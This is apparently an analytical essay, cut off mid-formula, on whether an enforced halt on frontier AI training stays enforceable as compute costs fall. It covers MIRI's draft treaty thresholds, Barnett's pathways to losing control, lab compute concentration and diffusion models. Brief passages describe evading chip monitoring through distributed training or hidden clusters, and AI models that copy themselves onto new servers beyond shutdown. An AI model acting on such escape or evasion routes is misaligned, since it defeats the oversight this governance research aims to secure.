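# Falling costs of frontier AI and the number of actors a halt would have to bind

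## What a halt would forbid and what it means for a capability to get cheaper

Frontier AI means the most capable AI systems at a given date and the developers that build them, most of which are American or Chinese. Some researchers think that further progress could end in catastrophe and have proposed a halt, an enforced stop on training AI systems beyond a set level. A pause, in which a company suspends its own work for a while, is much easier to achieve. The proposals for a halt mostly rely on controlling hardware. Building a frontier system takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips, so few organisations can do it and inspectors have some hope of finding them.

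That hope depends on costs. Each year developers need less computation and money to build a system of a given ability, and frontier knowledge also spreads by copying. The prospects of a halt therefore depend on how many firms and states can reach the frontier, how fast that number grows, and whether there is a date after which nobody could enforce it.

### How developers make a model, and why governments count compute

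Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, divide a model's life into development and deployment. Developers first choose an architecture, the structure of the network, and then collect and filter an enormous amount of data. In pre-training, an algorithm adjusts the network's parameters, or weights, as the network processes that data. These are the billions of numbers that determine how the network turns an input into an output, and anyone with a copy of them and enough hardware can run the model. In post-training, the developer trains the model further on narrower material, such as instructions paired with good answers, human ratings of its replies, or practice with software tools. In deployment, people send the model prompts and it computes replies, a process called inference.

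Every stage uses compute, which means both the chips and the work they do. The unit of work is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on numbers with a decimal point. Pistillo and colleagues compare the total FLOP of a training run to the distance a car has travelled, and a chip's speed, in FLOP per second, to the car's speed. A slow cluster can therefore complete the same training run as a fast one if its owner waits long enough, which matters a lot for enforcement. Training is by far the largest single use of compute. For GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020, they cite an estimate of 3 × 10^23 FLOP for training and 3 × 10^11 for a single inference, so training took as much compute as a trillion inferences. With hundreds of millions of users, inference can still use more compute in total than training.

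Compute appeals to regulators because chips are manufactured objects, which are easier to police than algorithms, which are ideas, or data, which is easy to copy. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that campaigns for a halt, points out in its *Summary* (2026) that most AI chips come from one designer, Nvidia, and one manufacturer, TSMC, which uses machines that only ASML makes. A developer can also estimate how many FLOP a training run will use before starting it. MIRI would prefer to limit what models can do, but *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains that nobody knows a model's abilities until after training, when it may be too late to contain them.

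FLOP is still a rough measure. A developer with better data and algorithms gets a stronger model from fewer operations, and researchers understand the gains from post-training and inference less well than those from pre-training. There is also no agreed way to count FLOP. Most estimates cover only the final pre-training run. The European Union's AI Act adds fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data, and the definition in Anthony Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025) also includes data preparation. Two laws with the same threshold could therefore differ in strictness. Pistillo and colleagues conclude that a compute threshold should serve as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny of a model. A halt would rely more heavily on the threshold, because crossing it would be illegal.

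### Two costs that move in opposite directions

People who say that AI is getting cheaper usually mean that it costs less to match something a developer has already done. Heim and Pilz give an example in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*. Training a classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs used to test image recognition, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

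The cost of a fixed capability is the number of operations it requires multiplied by the price of an operation, and both fell. Heim and Pilz report that the computation a dollar could buy doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021, or a factor of four over the four years in question. Better algorithms halved the operations needed for this accuracy every nine months between 2012 and 2022, or a factor of about 40 over the same four years. Together, the two trends predict a fall of roughly 160 times, close to the 200 or more that the prices imply. So most of the saving came from better algorithms rather than better chips. An image classifier is a small, narrow system, so its rate of decline can't be assumed to hold for large language models, whose costs have their own, more disputed estimates.

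Building a frontier model has become more expensive, even as matching an older one has become cheaper. Pistillo and colleagues cite research which found that the compute used to train notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and May 2024. The amount of computation a dollar could buy grew only about 1.4-fold a year, so spending on a leading model had to roughly triple annually. A direct estimate of training costs from 2009 to 2022 gives about the same rate.

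Heim and Pilz trace both patterns to the same improvements in efficiency. More actors can afford a given capability as its cost falls, which they call the access effect. Every budget also buys more capability than before, so the largest spenders move ahead as well. They call this the performance effect. In their simple model, where all actors get the same improvements and keep their budgets constant, the large investors reach each new capability first and others follow later. In practice, the leaders have also raised their budgets faster than others, which widens the gap.

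The access effect is the troublesome one for a halt. If a level of capability is dangerous, it is dangerous in the hands of anyone who reaches it, even if a richer company got there three years earlier. A halt on large training runs stops the leaders from pulling further ahead, but it does not by itself stop existing capabilities from getting cheaper.

### Four routes from the frontier to everyone else

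Better algorithms and cheaper hardware let a developer reproduce a capability independently at lower cost. The other two routes start from somebody else's finished model. In distillation, a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one to gain part of its ability without repeating all the work behind it. When a company publishes a model's weights, others can download the model itself. Heim and Pilz describe this kind of spread as irreversible, since the company cannot recall the copies.

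These routes weaken a FLOP limit in different ways. Better algorithms make the limit out of date. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how far governments could enforce the various proposals, notes that regulators would have to keep lowering the limit to cover the same danger. Cheaper and faster hardware leaves the limit correct but makes it harder to enforce, because the same run fits into a smaller building. Distillation can allow a run below the limit to reproduce a capability that first took a run above it. Published weights remove the need for a new pre-training run, so a halt has to deal separately with models that already exist.

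### What MIRI's agreement would forbid

The draft by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, shows what a halt might look like on paper. They work at MIRI, and their aim is to prevent superintelligence, by which they mean AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until someone knows how to build it safely. The United States and China would lead a coalition and other states would join. Its main rules on training and chips are these:

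- Nobody may train a new model with more than 10^24 FLOP.
- Anyone planning a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP must submit the code and data beforehand and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site. A technical body can pause the run if it sees something worrying.
- Runs below 10^22 FLOP need no permission.
- Nobody may put more than 10^23 FLOP of further training into a model that predates the agreement.
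- States must register every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s within 120 days and bring it into a monitored facility. The H100 is an Nvidia AI chip that serves as the common yardstick for computing power.
- People may go on using existing models, however much compute went into them.

Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI compares them to the cluster of a well-funded university lab. Scher and colleagues chose this number of chips to fit the training limits. On optimistic but realistic assumptions about efficiency, 16 H100s take about a week to perform 10^22 FLOP and two years to perform 10^24. The owner of a small unregistered cluster could therefore cross the monitoring threshold unnoticed but would find it impractical to reach the banned one. The post-training limit is easier to reach, since the same chips would perform 10^23 FLOP in about ten weeks.

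Scher and colleagues treat old models this way because they accept that no government can stop people from running models whose weights are published. As of mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had used more than 10^24 FLOP, and many of them were, or would soon be, available for download. They think governments can still stop people from substantially upgrading these models, which takes far more compute than ordinary use.

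Because of the access effect, the draft also restricts research, though it describes this as an unwelcome step. It relies on an estimate that the number of operations needed for a given capability falls about threefold a year. If that continued during a halt, the size of cluster that inspectors have to watch would shrink just as fast, eventually to that of a consumer computer. The agreement would therefore control or ban work on more efficient training methods and faster AI chips, with exemptions for narrow applications such as medical diagnosis.

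### Where to draw the line

Other authors would set the limit much higher. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Pause Button", a system of controls on chips, clusters and supply chains that could block training runs above an agreed size. Aguirre wants to prevent the development of autonomous systems smarter than people while keeping AI tools. Andrea Miotti and colleagues make a similar case in *A Narrow Path* (2025). Koopmanschap and Barten have collected the numbers. The conversions into H100s below use that chip's standard rating of about 10^15 FLOP per second.

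| Proposal | Ban on training above | Licence or monitoring above | Ban on processing speed above | Licence or monitoring of speed above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues (MIRI) | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | none | 16 H100s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | none | none | none |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^19 FLOP/s (about 10,000 H100s) | 10^17 FLOP/s (about 100 H100s) |
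| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^20 FLOP/s (about 100,000 H100s) | 10^18 FLOP/s (about 1,000 H100s) |

With the efficiency that Scher and colleagues assume, a developer who wanted to break the ban within 100 days would need about 120 H100s to pass 10^24 FLOP, 1,200 to pass 10^25, and nearly 120,000 to pass 10^27. At 2025 prices, the chips alone would cost under $4 million in the first case, somewhat under $40 million in the second, and nearly $4 billion in the third. A great many companies, universities and rich individuals could afford the first, but only large corporations and states could afford the third, and they would have trouble hiding the chips.

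This is why the choice of limit largely determines how many actors a halt has to bind. A high limit binds only a few, who are easy to spot, but it leaves a lot of training legal, and developers can do more within the limit as algorithms improve. GPT-4, in 2023, was the first model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and a ban at 10^27 would leave room for runs a hundred times larger than that threshold. A low limit gives more margin, but inspectors have to watch many more people from the start. MIRI chose low limits even though it grants that 100,000 chips on a 10^26 run are much easier to notice than 1,000 chips on a 10^24 run, and that governments probably cannot monitor clusters of 16 chips reliably. The companion website to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book that argues for a halt, suggests an even lower chip limit of eight H100s in *But you're advocating control of how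 many advanced AI computer chips individuals can own*. It argues that too strict a limit would hamper a few people's projects, while too loose a limit would kill everyone.

MIRI's ban would go further than a freeze, which would only prevent anyone from building a system more capable than the best existing one. MIRI's cap is below the frontier, so developers could not repeat some of the training runs they have already done. The cap is 10^24 FLOP, while DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10^24 to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24, and neither was quite at the frontier. MIRI did not consider the frontier models of the time dangerous in the relevant sense. It argues for the lower cap because nobody knows how much compute superintelligence would take, and because it expected one or two years to pass before any agreement took effect, by which time 10^24 FLOP would produce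 a more capable model. Scher and colleagues cite two arms control treaties as precedents. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required the great naval powers to scrap dozens of capital ships, and the START treaty of 1991 required the United States and the Soviet Union to phase out more than four thousand warheads each.

Even a freeze on capability would be hard to define in FLOP. If governments set the limit at the largest training run so far, developers with better algorithms could stay within it and still produce a model more capable than any that exists. To keep capability from rising, governments would have to set the limit lower, keep reducing it, or stop the research that gets more capability from each operation.

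## The view that a halt becomes unenforceable as costs fall

Governments that keep lowering a training limit may end up with one that nobody can enforce. *The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026) makes the fullest case for this worry. Peter Barnett works at MIRI and helped to draft its agreement, which he takes as his model of a halt. He asks whether the major governments could still stop further frontier AI development if they later decided it was too risky, rather than whether they should stop AI development today. He thinks they could lose that ability, in some cases permanently, and that several of the trends leading there are already under way.

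### What counts as a dangerous model

Barnett worries about models he calls "catastrophically dangerous", a term he defines broadly. A model qualifies if it can cause catastrophic harm directly or substantially help someone develop another model that does. It also qualifies if someone could modify it to do either. The term therefore covers a model that could not hurt anyone by itself but does AI research well enough to produce one that could, or would do so after further training.

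A broad definition makes sense because a government that banned only directly harmful models would permit their precursors, and would then have to stop everyone who held a precursor from developing it into a harmful model. But a broad definition also brings the deadline closer, since developers will presumably build a model that speeds up AI research before one that can cause a catastrophe unaided.

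### Restricting training and restricting use

A frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 AI chips to train but only a few to run. MIRI's draft relies on this difference when it restricts training but leaves people free to use existing models. Barnett thinks this is safe only because no existing model is catastrophically dangerous. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, his colleague Scher (2025) says the same of the treaty he helped draft.

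Falling costs undermine this arrangement gradually. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls between threefold and sixtyfold a year. Governments can keep lowering the legal limit to match, but this helps little once a dangerous run needs so few chips that inspectors don't know about them. A hypothetical dangerous model that needs 10^27 FLOP today would come within MIRI's cap of 10^24 FLOP after a little over six years at the slower rate, and after about twenty months at the faster one. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as the limit falls, well before the monitoring of declared ones.

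Distributed training creates the same problem even if the total compute required does not fall. A developer can divide one large run among many small, legal clusters that exchange results over a network. Governments could cap the memory of unregistered clusters or reduce their permitted size, but either measure would make the halt more intrusive. So would asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, and Barnett admits that a competent adversary might evade this monitoring.

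The situation changes much more abruptly once somebody has trained a dangerous model. Governments then have to control its use, so inspectors must find every cluster that could run it and check what the chips are doing. They could try to detect forbidden work, such as designing biological weapons, or confirm that the chips run only approved models. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) calls this difficult because inspectors have to know about and monitor all inference. An unregistered cluster too small to train anything dangerous doesn't undermine a ban on training, but it does undermine a ban on using a particular model if it is big enough to run that model.

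Barnett argues that nobody could prove they had deleted a dangerous model. The weights of the leading open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Ordinary training also produces many copies, because developers run the model on many chips at once and regularly save its state. Even with tamper-proof logs, someone might reconstruct the weights from physical traces such as a chip's power use. The developer has the easiest access to the weights and may well want to keep a copy. A government could therefore actually have its model deleted and still fail to convince its rival, which would have reason to keep its own dangerous model.

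Publication or theft of the weights would be worse. Barnett also considers models that can acquire computing power and copy themselves to new servers without human help. He cites a RAND report on extreme ways to stop such a model, including electromagnetic pulses from high-altitude explosions and shutting down the global internet. He doubts that even these would be enough.

### Fifteen pathways

Barnett lists fifteen developments that would make a halt harder or impossible, sorts them into four groups, and rates how hard each would be to reverse.

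| Group | Reversible | Difficult to reverse | Almost impossible to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures of hardware governance | Subversion of chip monitoring | Loss of track of existing chips; loss of track of new production | none |
| Erosion of the training limit | none | Distributed training; failure of research restrictions | Algorithmic progress; new paradigms and inference scaling |
| Dangerous models | none | none | Development; release of the weights; release of autonomous models |
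| Political obstacles | AI companies' influence; refusal of international inspections; weak deterrence and enforcement | Dependence on AI and public support for it; geopolitical changes | none |

"New paradigms" are methods of building AI that need far less compute than today's methods. Inference scaling means letting a model work longer on a problem, which can improve its abilities without a larger training run.

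The five entries in the last column all concern software or ideas. Governments can round up chips, at great expense, and a state that refuses inspectors may later admit them. But nobody can recall published weights or make researchers forget a better algorithm. For algorithms, the rating makes most sense for progress already made, because governments might still slow further progress by restricting research, as MIRI's draft would.

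For hardware, Barnett is concerned with the absolute number of chips that governments can't locate. Even if nine-tenths of the world's chips sat in well-known data centers, the rest might be enough for a large secret training run. He points to smuggling and to the fast-growing number of chips in smaller countries. Governments may add to the problem, since a state that expects a ban has a reason to stockpile chips beforehand.

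The pathways also make each other worse. Untracked chips make distributed training and better algorithms more dangerous, because there is more hardware to use them on. By Barnett's count, eight of the other fourteen pathways could directly cause someone to develop a catastrophically dangerous model, and development could lead to release. Models that can do AI research would also create a feedback loop. Inspectors can feasibly interview human researchers about their work while only a small population has the skills to advance the frontier. If a model can do the research instead, restrictions on people achieve far less, algorithms improve faster, and the next dangerous model needs less compute.

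This map shows how several moderate failures could combine to defeat a halt, but not how likely that is. Barnett gives no probabilities for the pathways and no sizes for the effects between them, so readers can't tell a weak link from a decisive one.

### Why Barnett wants governments to act early

Barnett thinks nobody can name a date after which a halt would fail, because there are no clear "points of no return". Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or knows before training what a model will be able to do. Researchers also can't reliably measure whether a model is capable enough to drive dangerous AI research on its own. Governments might therefore discover only afterwards that they had passed the threshold, a situation Scher compares to driving towards a cliff edge in fog.

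Scher and colleagues concede that if the compute required fell exactly threefold every year, there would be plenty of signs that the agreement was becoming unstable. They are concerned about sudden jumps, and cite an estimate that the transformer, the architecture behind modern language models, reduced the operations needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress.

Barnett concludes that governments should prepare now by finding existing stockpiles of chips, requiring new chips to report their location, and encouraging small customers to rent computing power remotely instead of buying hardware. He also wants them to keep chip manufacturing concentrated, fund better monitoring technology, make developers report dangerous capabilities, and begin talks between the United States and China. These measures stop short of a halt, and he expects them to cost relatively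 little.

Scher and Thiergart give another reason to start early, one that does not depend on where the point of no return lies. Most of the verification methods they reviewed in 2024 needed years of research and development before anyone could use them. A government that waited until the danger was obvious might have the political support for a halt but lack the equipment to verify it.

Many people who accept the need to prepare want to go further. MIRI as an organisation favours building an "off switch" for AI development and then probably using it. *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) calls for a prohibition now, before another warning shot. Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, says in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) that he would probably slow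 AI development now, until the security and governance needed to slow it more sharply are in place.

The essay *Radical Optionality* argues that governments should prepare but go no further. Its reasons are that strict rules could drive developers to countries with less oversight, and that regulators are too uncertain about the risks to have much idea what to restrict. Barnett's recommendations are fairly close to this position, although he is more confident that governments will need the option of a halt.

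His claim that preparation has few drawbacks deserves more scrutiny than he gives it. Steering small buyers towards remote access would leave more of the world's computing power with a few large companies. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, an essay that supports gaining the ability to restrain AI, raises the worry that international restraint tends to concentrate power and centralise development. Its author also fears an "overhang", in which progress builds up during the restraint and then reaches a society that has not adapted to it.

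### Which steps hold up

The contrast between training and use is the best-supported part of the argument. Developers train models on enormous clusters and run them on small ones, and there is no accepted way to prove that every copy of a file has been deleted. Strong security could reduce this problem if a developer kept the weights inside one closely monitored data center, but it would have to be in place before training started.

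A few chips might be enough for a model that helps its user make a weapon, but it is less clear that they are enough for every kind of danger in Barnett's definition. A model that is dangerous because it automates AI research may need far more, both to run many copies and to test the ideas they produce. In *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem*, danielms (2026) argues that smaller labs can't use today's open-weight models to start a cycle of self-improvement, because the research itself takes so much compute. The author works for a company that serves such models, but the argument doesn't depend on the author's word. Barnett accepts a version of this objection for inference scaling, where a dangerous amount of computation might be possible only on large, monitored clusters. For research, he says that a model could drive rapid progress through inference alone, but he does little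 to show how much inference that would take.

Barnett also assumes that costs would keep falling for people with small clusters. Costs have fallen, but part of that decline may be available only to large developers. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), the largest gains in training efficiency depend on scale, and limits on compute could substantially slow the discovery of new ones. The experiments in *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) similarly found that methods that depend on large amounts of compute did nothing for a small model or made it slightly worse. The main estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the savings are equal at every scale, and the paper leaves testing that assumption to future work.

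If these results also apply to a halt, it could last much longer. If limits on compute and research reduced the annual improvement from threefold to 1.2-fold, the hypothetical model that needs 10^27 FLOP would take almost forty years to come within MIRI's cap, instead of six. The research restrictions are therefore crucial, but Scher regards them as one of the treaty's weak points because they look hard to verify.

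Barnett also states as fact that no catastrophically dangerous model exists yet, but this is uncertain. His definition includes models that someone could modify into useful AI researchers, and he says that nobody can measure where that threshold lies. Christiano expects much faster progress within a year or two as AI begins to automate AI research. If an existing model meets Barnett's definition, a halt that restricts only training would be too late by his standard.

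If training a dangerous model below the limit stayed impossible for many years, small hidden clusters would hardly matter, and inspectors could concentrate on large ones. In *Is a pause enforceable?*, Koopmanschap and Barten write that a pause seems enforceable as long as a dangerous run needs more than roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. Governments could set a higher limit than MIRI's, which would bind fewer people.

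There would still be a reason to hurry, because a leading company might train the dangerous model itself on a publicly known cluster. This could happen even if costs stopped falling, because it depends on how fast the frontier advances. A halt that began before this training run would prevent it and leave others with no dangerous model to copy. A later halt would have to deal with weights that might be anywhere. Barnett's case for acting soon therefore rests mainly on the speed of the leading developers, while falling costs matter more for how long a halt could last.

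## The view that the frontier stays in few hands

A halt would be much easier to enforce if it only had to bind the developers at the frontier. Old capabilities get cheaper every year, but new ones cost more than ever, and only a handful of companies can pay for them. On this view, governments need to stop those companies from training something better than GPT-4, and the companies depend on data centers too big to hide. Governments needn't worry much about how many people can train something like GPT-4 itself.

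### Why the largest investors get there first

The access and performance effects come from a model in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023). A shorter version of the paper appeared at AAAI, a large AI conference, in 2025.

In the model, a developer spends i dollars on compute. The price of hardware determines how many operations, b, that money buys, so b = h(i). The quality of the algorithms determines the performance, p, that the developer gets from those operations, so p = a(b). Performance therefore depends on spending as p = a(h(i)). Hardware and algorithms both improve, so the same spending yields higher performance each year.

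As costs fall, the curve of performance against spending shifts, so that a given level of performance takes less money to reach (the access effect) and a given budget produces a better model (the performance effect). Both effects come from the same shift, so as long as extra spending still improves a model, whatever helps the small developer also helps the large one.

Suppose a dollar of training buys four times as much each year. This is a little less than the combined effect of a threefold annual gain from algorithms and the 49% annual gain in chip performance per dollar reported in *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the research organisation Epoch AI. One developer spends $1 billion a year on training and another spends $50 million. A dangerous capability, X, would cost $3 billion to train today. The last three columns give the value of each developer's training run at today's prices.

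| Year | Cost of X | Large budget, constant | Small budget, constant | Large budget, growing 3.5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $3 billion | $1 billion | $50 million | $1 billion |
| 1 | $750 million | $4 billion | $200 million | $14 billion |
| 2 | $188 million | $16 billion | $800 million | $196 billion |
| 3 | $47 million | $64 billion | $3.2 billion | $2,744 billion |

The large developer reaches X in year 1 and the small one in year 3. By then the large developer's run is still worth twenty times as much as the small one's, so the large developer has probably found further capabilities that the small one lacks.

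The last column replaces the model's assumption of constant budgets with 3.5-fold growth, Epoch's estimate of how fast frontier training costs are rising. This raises the leader's advantage from 20 times to more than 850 times. Pilz and colleagues also point out that the leaders increasingly keep their methods secret. OpenAI published details of the architecture, data and algorithms behind GPT-2 in 2019, but almost none for GPT-4 in 2023. Several large companies also design their own chips, which probably cost them less to use than they cost their customers.

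The model leaves out copying, which helps followers. With a fourfold annual gain, a lab with a tenth of the leader's budget should trail by about twenty months. Yet in October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the best open-weight model, from the Chinese company Z.ai, only six to seven months behind the closed frontier on cyber capabilities. Z.ai's compute spending in 2025 was well under a tenth of Anthropic's. The comparison covers only one field, but it suggests that followers benefit considerably from the leaders' work.

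### Can followers make up for less compute?

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) considers whether a lab with a tenth of the leaders' compute could catch up through better methods. Those methods would have to help it much more than they help the leaders, since an improvement that helps both equally leaves the gap unchanged.

Inventing better algorithms probably won't let trailing developers catch up with the leaders. Researchers need a lot of compute to test ideas at scale, and the leaders can pay for better staff. Junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, against $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Copying the leaders' ideas helps more. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein-folding model, within seven months of its release. But a follower still has to train its own model, which might take three months,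 and the leaders can copy the follower's ideas in return. Training on a stronger model's outputs looks most useful, and Epoch guesses that it shrinks a tenfold gap several-fold without closing it.

The essay acknowledges that the evidence for this is patchy. Its conclusion is also about who can compete at the frontier, which is harder than reaching a level the frontier passed a year ago.

### Why cheaper training hasn't reduced spending

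AI companies did not buy fewer chips after DeepSeek trained its V3 model with about a tenth of the compute behind comparable models, although many commentators predicted they would. If they had, falling costs would have reduced the leaders' advantage over other developers, because the leaders would have had less use for their money.

Spending on AI rose as efficiency improved. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) calls this a classic Jevons paradox, in which using a resource more efficiently increases total use of it. In an essay, Epoch AI accepts the conclusion but questions the analogy, because efficiency gains in energy, the usual example, mostly reduce consumption today, and no economic law requires AI to behave differently.

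The essay relies on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how strongly buyers switch to something when its relative price falls. A fall in the price of AI raises relative spending on it only if the elasticity is above one. If the elasticity is two, halving the price leads firms to use four times as much AI relative to other things, so their relative spending on it doubles. If the elasticity is one half, the same price cut raises relative use by only about 40%, and relative spending falls by about 30%. Epoch expects the elasticity for AI to stay above one because AI may replace human labour, which accounts for about 60% of American GDP, while all computing hardware accounts for about 0.6%.

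The history of computing gives this argument less support. Computers became much cheaper throughout the second half of the twentieth century, and spending on them rose to about 1% of GDP by 2000. That share then fell, even though computers kept getting cheaper, possibly because most people who wanted one already had one. AI spending could follow the same path if models stopped gaining valuable new abilities.

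Spending has so far risen by more than three orders of magnitude while algorithms improved rapidly. This shows that efficiency doesn't have to reduce spending, but not that efficiency caused the increase. The additional spending could also fund new entrants instead of going to the same few firms, so the performance effect matters more to the case for concentration than the rebound does. Epoch argues that DeepSeek's main innovations also work at very large scale, so the companies with the most chips can gain from them too.

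### What the frontier now costs

Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, estimated that the cost of the largest training runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. Their summary, *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (2024), projected that the largest models would cost over a billion dollars by 2027.

More recent estimates of the pace differ. Epoch's 3.5-fold annual growth would multiply costs about sixtyfold between GPT-4's release in March 2023 and July 2026. But Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts the most expensive run in Epoch's own database and finds only a tenfold rise over that period, to hundreds of millions of dollars. Secrecy may explain part of the difference, since there is little data on the training of closed frontier models since early 2025. The largest run Epoch lists is still Grok 4, at about 5 ×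 10^26 FLOP.

The final training run is also a small part of what developers spend on research and development (R&D) compute. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that it made up about 10% of the $5 billion OpenAI spent on R&D compute in 2024. Most of the rest went on experiments, synthetic data and other research. Over roughly comparable periods, the final run's share was 12% of $216 million at Z.ai and 23% of $141 million at MiniMax, another Chinese company. Leading therefore costs far more than the final training run. A follower that already knows what works may be able to skip much of the exploration, but Denain and Wu could not confirm that followers do, because they had data on only three companies and the error bars were wide.

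Total spending is a better measure of what it takes to stay in front. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, against $433 million in all of 2023. A one-gigawatt data center costs about $38 billion up front. The largest known data center, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s. At the efficiency that Scher and colleagues assume, it could perform 10^27 FLOP, the highest limit in any halt proposal, in about eight days. Meta expects to have a site more than twice as large by January 2028.

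Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute the five best-equipped American developers were using in December 2025:

| Developer | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
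| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

These five probably used less than half of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The rest ran recommendation systems, smaller developers' models and much else. But OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute was growing faster than the industry's. If they started with 20% of the world total and their compute kept growing a third faster than that total, they would have about 80% within five years. After that, they could not keep quadrupling their compute every year unless the whole industry grew faster, and AI investment was already approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026.

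Ownership of AI compute is more concentrated than its use. Epoch AI finds that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's supply at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of the compute they use. Governments could therefore enforce part of a halt through a few cloud providers, which also supply many smaller developers.

### From few leaders to an enforceable halt

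Pilz and colleagues want governments to scrutinise the largest investors and to use the delay before others catch up to build defences. They do not argue for a halt, though they say governments may need to prepare moratoria in case a capability proves intolerably dangerous. The claim that a halt need only bind a few actors is an inference from their model, and it is wrong because the number of actors who can lead is not the number who can reach a fixed level of capability.

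In the example above, suppose governments ban any model better than the one $1 billion buys today. On the first day they have to bind only the large developer. After a little over two years they have to bind everyone with $50 million to spend, and after less than four years everyone with $5 million. The leader's growing budget does not change these dates. In the table, the small developer reaches X in year 3 whether the leader is 20 times ahead or 850 times ahead.

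A halt would also stop the leaders from improving their models, which is what keeps them ahead. Pilz and colleagues discuss performance ceilings, where extra compute stops making a model more useful. Software for reading handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, after which the biggest spenders had little left to gain and everyone else caught up. A legal limit on capability would likewise let others catch up with any leader that obeyed it, because it would block the performance effect (efficiency gains making the leaders' models better) but not the access effect (more actors being able to afford a given capability). It would also weaken one of the defences they suggest, in which leading companies use their stronger models to protect against weaker models held by others.

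The 2023 paper recognises the problem when it discusses a proposal for frontier developers to pause together. It predicts that such a pause would work only while few actors have the dangerous capability. A longer pause might require global coordination and strict oversight of compute, and even those measures might not fully control the capability's spread.

A reasonable reply is that a halt might also slow the access effect by holding back the discovery of better algorithms. Modern language models, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from OpenAI and Google, which have far more compute than most. In the extreme case where algorithms stopped improving and chips delivered 49% more compute per dollar each year, the developer with $50 million would need about seven and a half years to match today's $1 billion run, instead of two. But followers could keep improving for some time without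 new discoveries, because the leaders already know things that others don't, and employees who change jobs take that knowledge with them.

Governments could also set the limit so high that few could cross it for years. Based on total sales to the end of 2025, the 29% of AI compute outside the five big owners comes to nearly 6 million H100-equivalents. At the efficiency assumed earlier, a 10^27 run takes nearly 120,000 of them for 100 days, so there would be enough for about fifty such runs, but only if the owners could bring scattered chips together. A 10^24 run needs only about 120, so the same chips could support nearly 50,000 of those with hardly any gathering. Concentration therefore helps a halt that has a high limit or lasts only a year or two. MIRI's draft has a low limit and would stay in force until someone knows how to build superintelligence safely, so it would have to bind far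 more actors than the five leading companies.

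## The view that capability will spread whatever is restricted

If a long halt would have to bind so many developers, governments might do better to plan for its failure. Several researchers think that limits on compute only delay the spread of a capability, and that societies should use the delay to prepare for wide access. Efficiency trends lend this view some support, since with a fourfold annual gain, cutting a developer's compute to a hundredth sets it back less than three and a half years.

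Researchers at MIT go further. They argue that developers with small budgets will eventually build models nearly as good as the leaders' newest ones.

### The meek models argument

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, compare two developers who both start by spending $1,000 on training. The leader's spending grows about 3.6-fold a year, while the "meek" developer goes on spending $1,000 per model. They measure performance by loss, which is a model's average error in predicting the next piece of text, so lower is better. They take the relation between loss and training compute, C, from earlier research on scaling:

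L(C) = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

More compute can't lower the 1.7, because human text is partly unpredictable. Training can reduce the other term, but halving it takes about 90 times as much compute.

Gundlach and colleagues assume that hardware improves 1.4-fold a year and algorithms 2.8-fold, for everyone. The meek developer's effective compute therefore grows 3.92-fold a year with no extra spending, and the leader's grows fourteenfold. If C₀ is the compute that $1,000 bought at the start, about 10^20 FLOP, the gap in loss after t years is:

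Gap = 1070 × [(3.92^t × C₀)^(−0.155) − (14^t × C₀)^(−0.155)]

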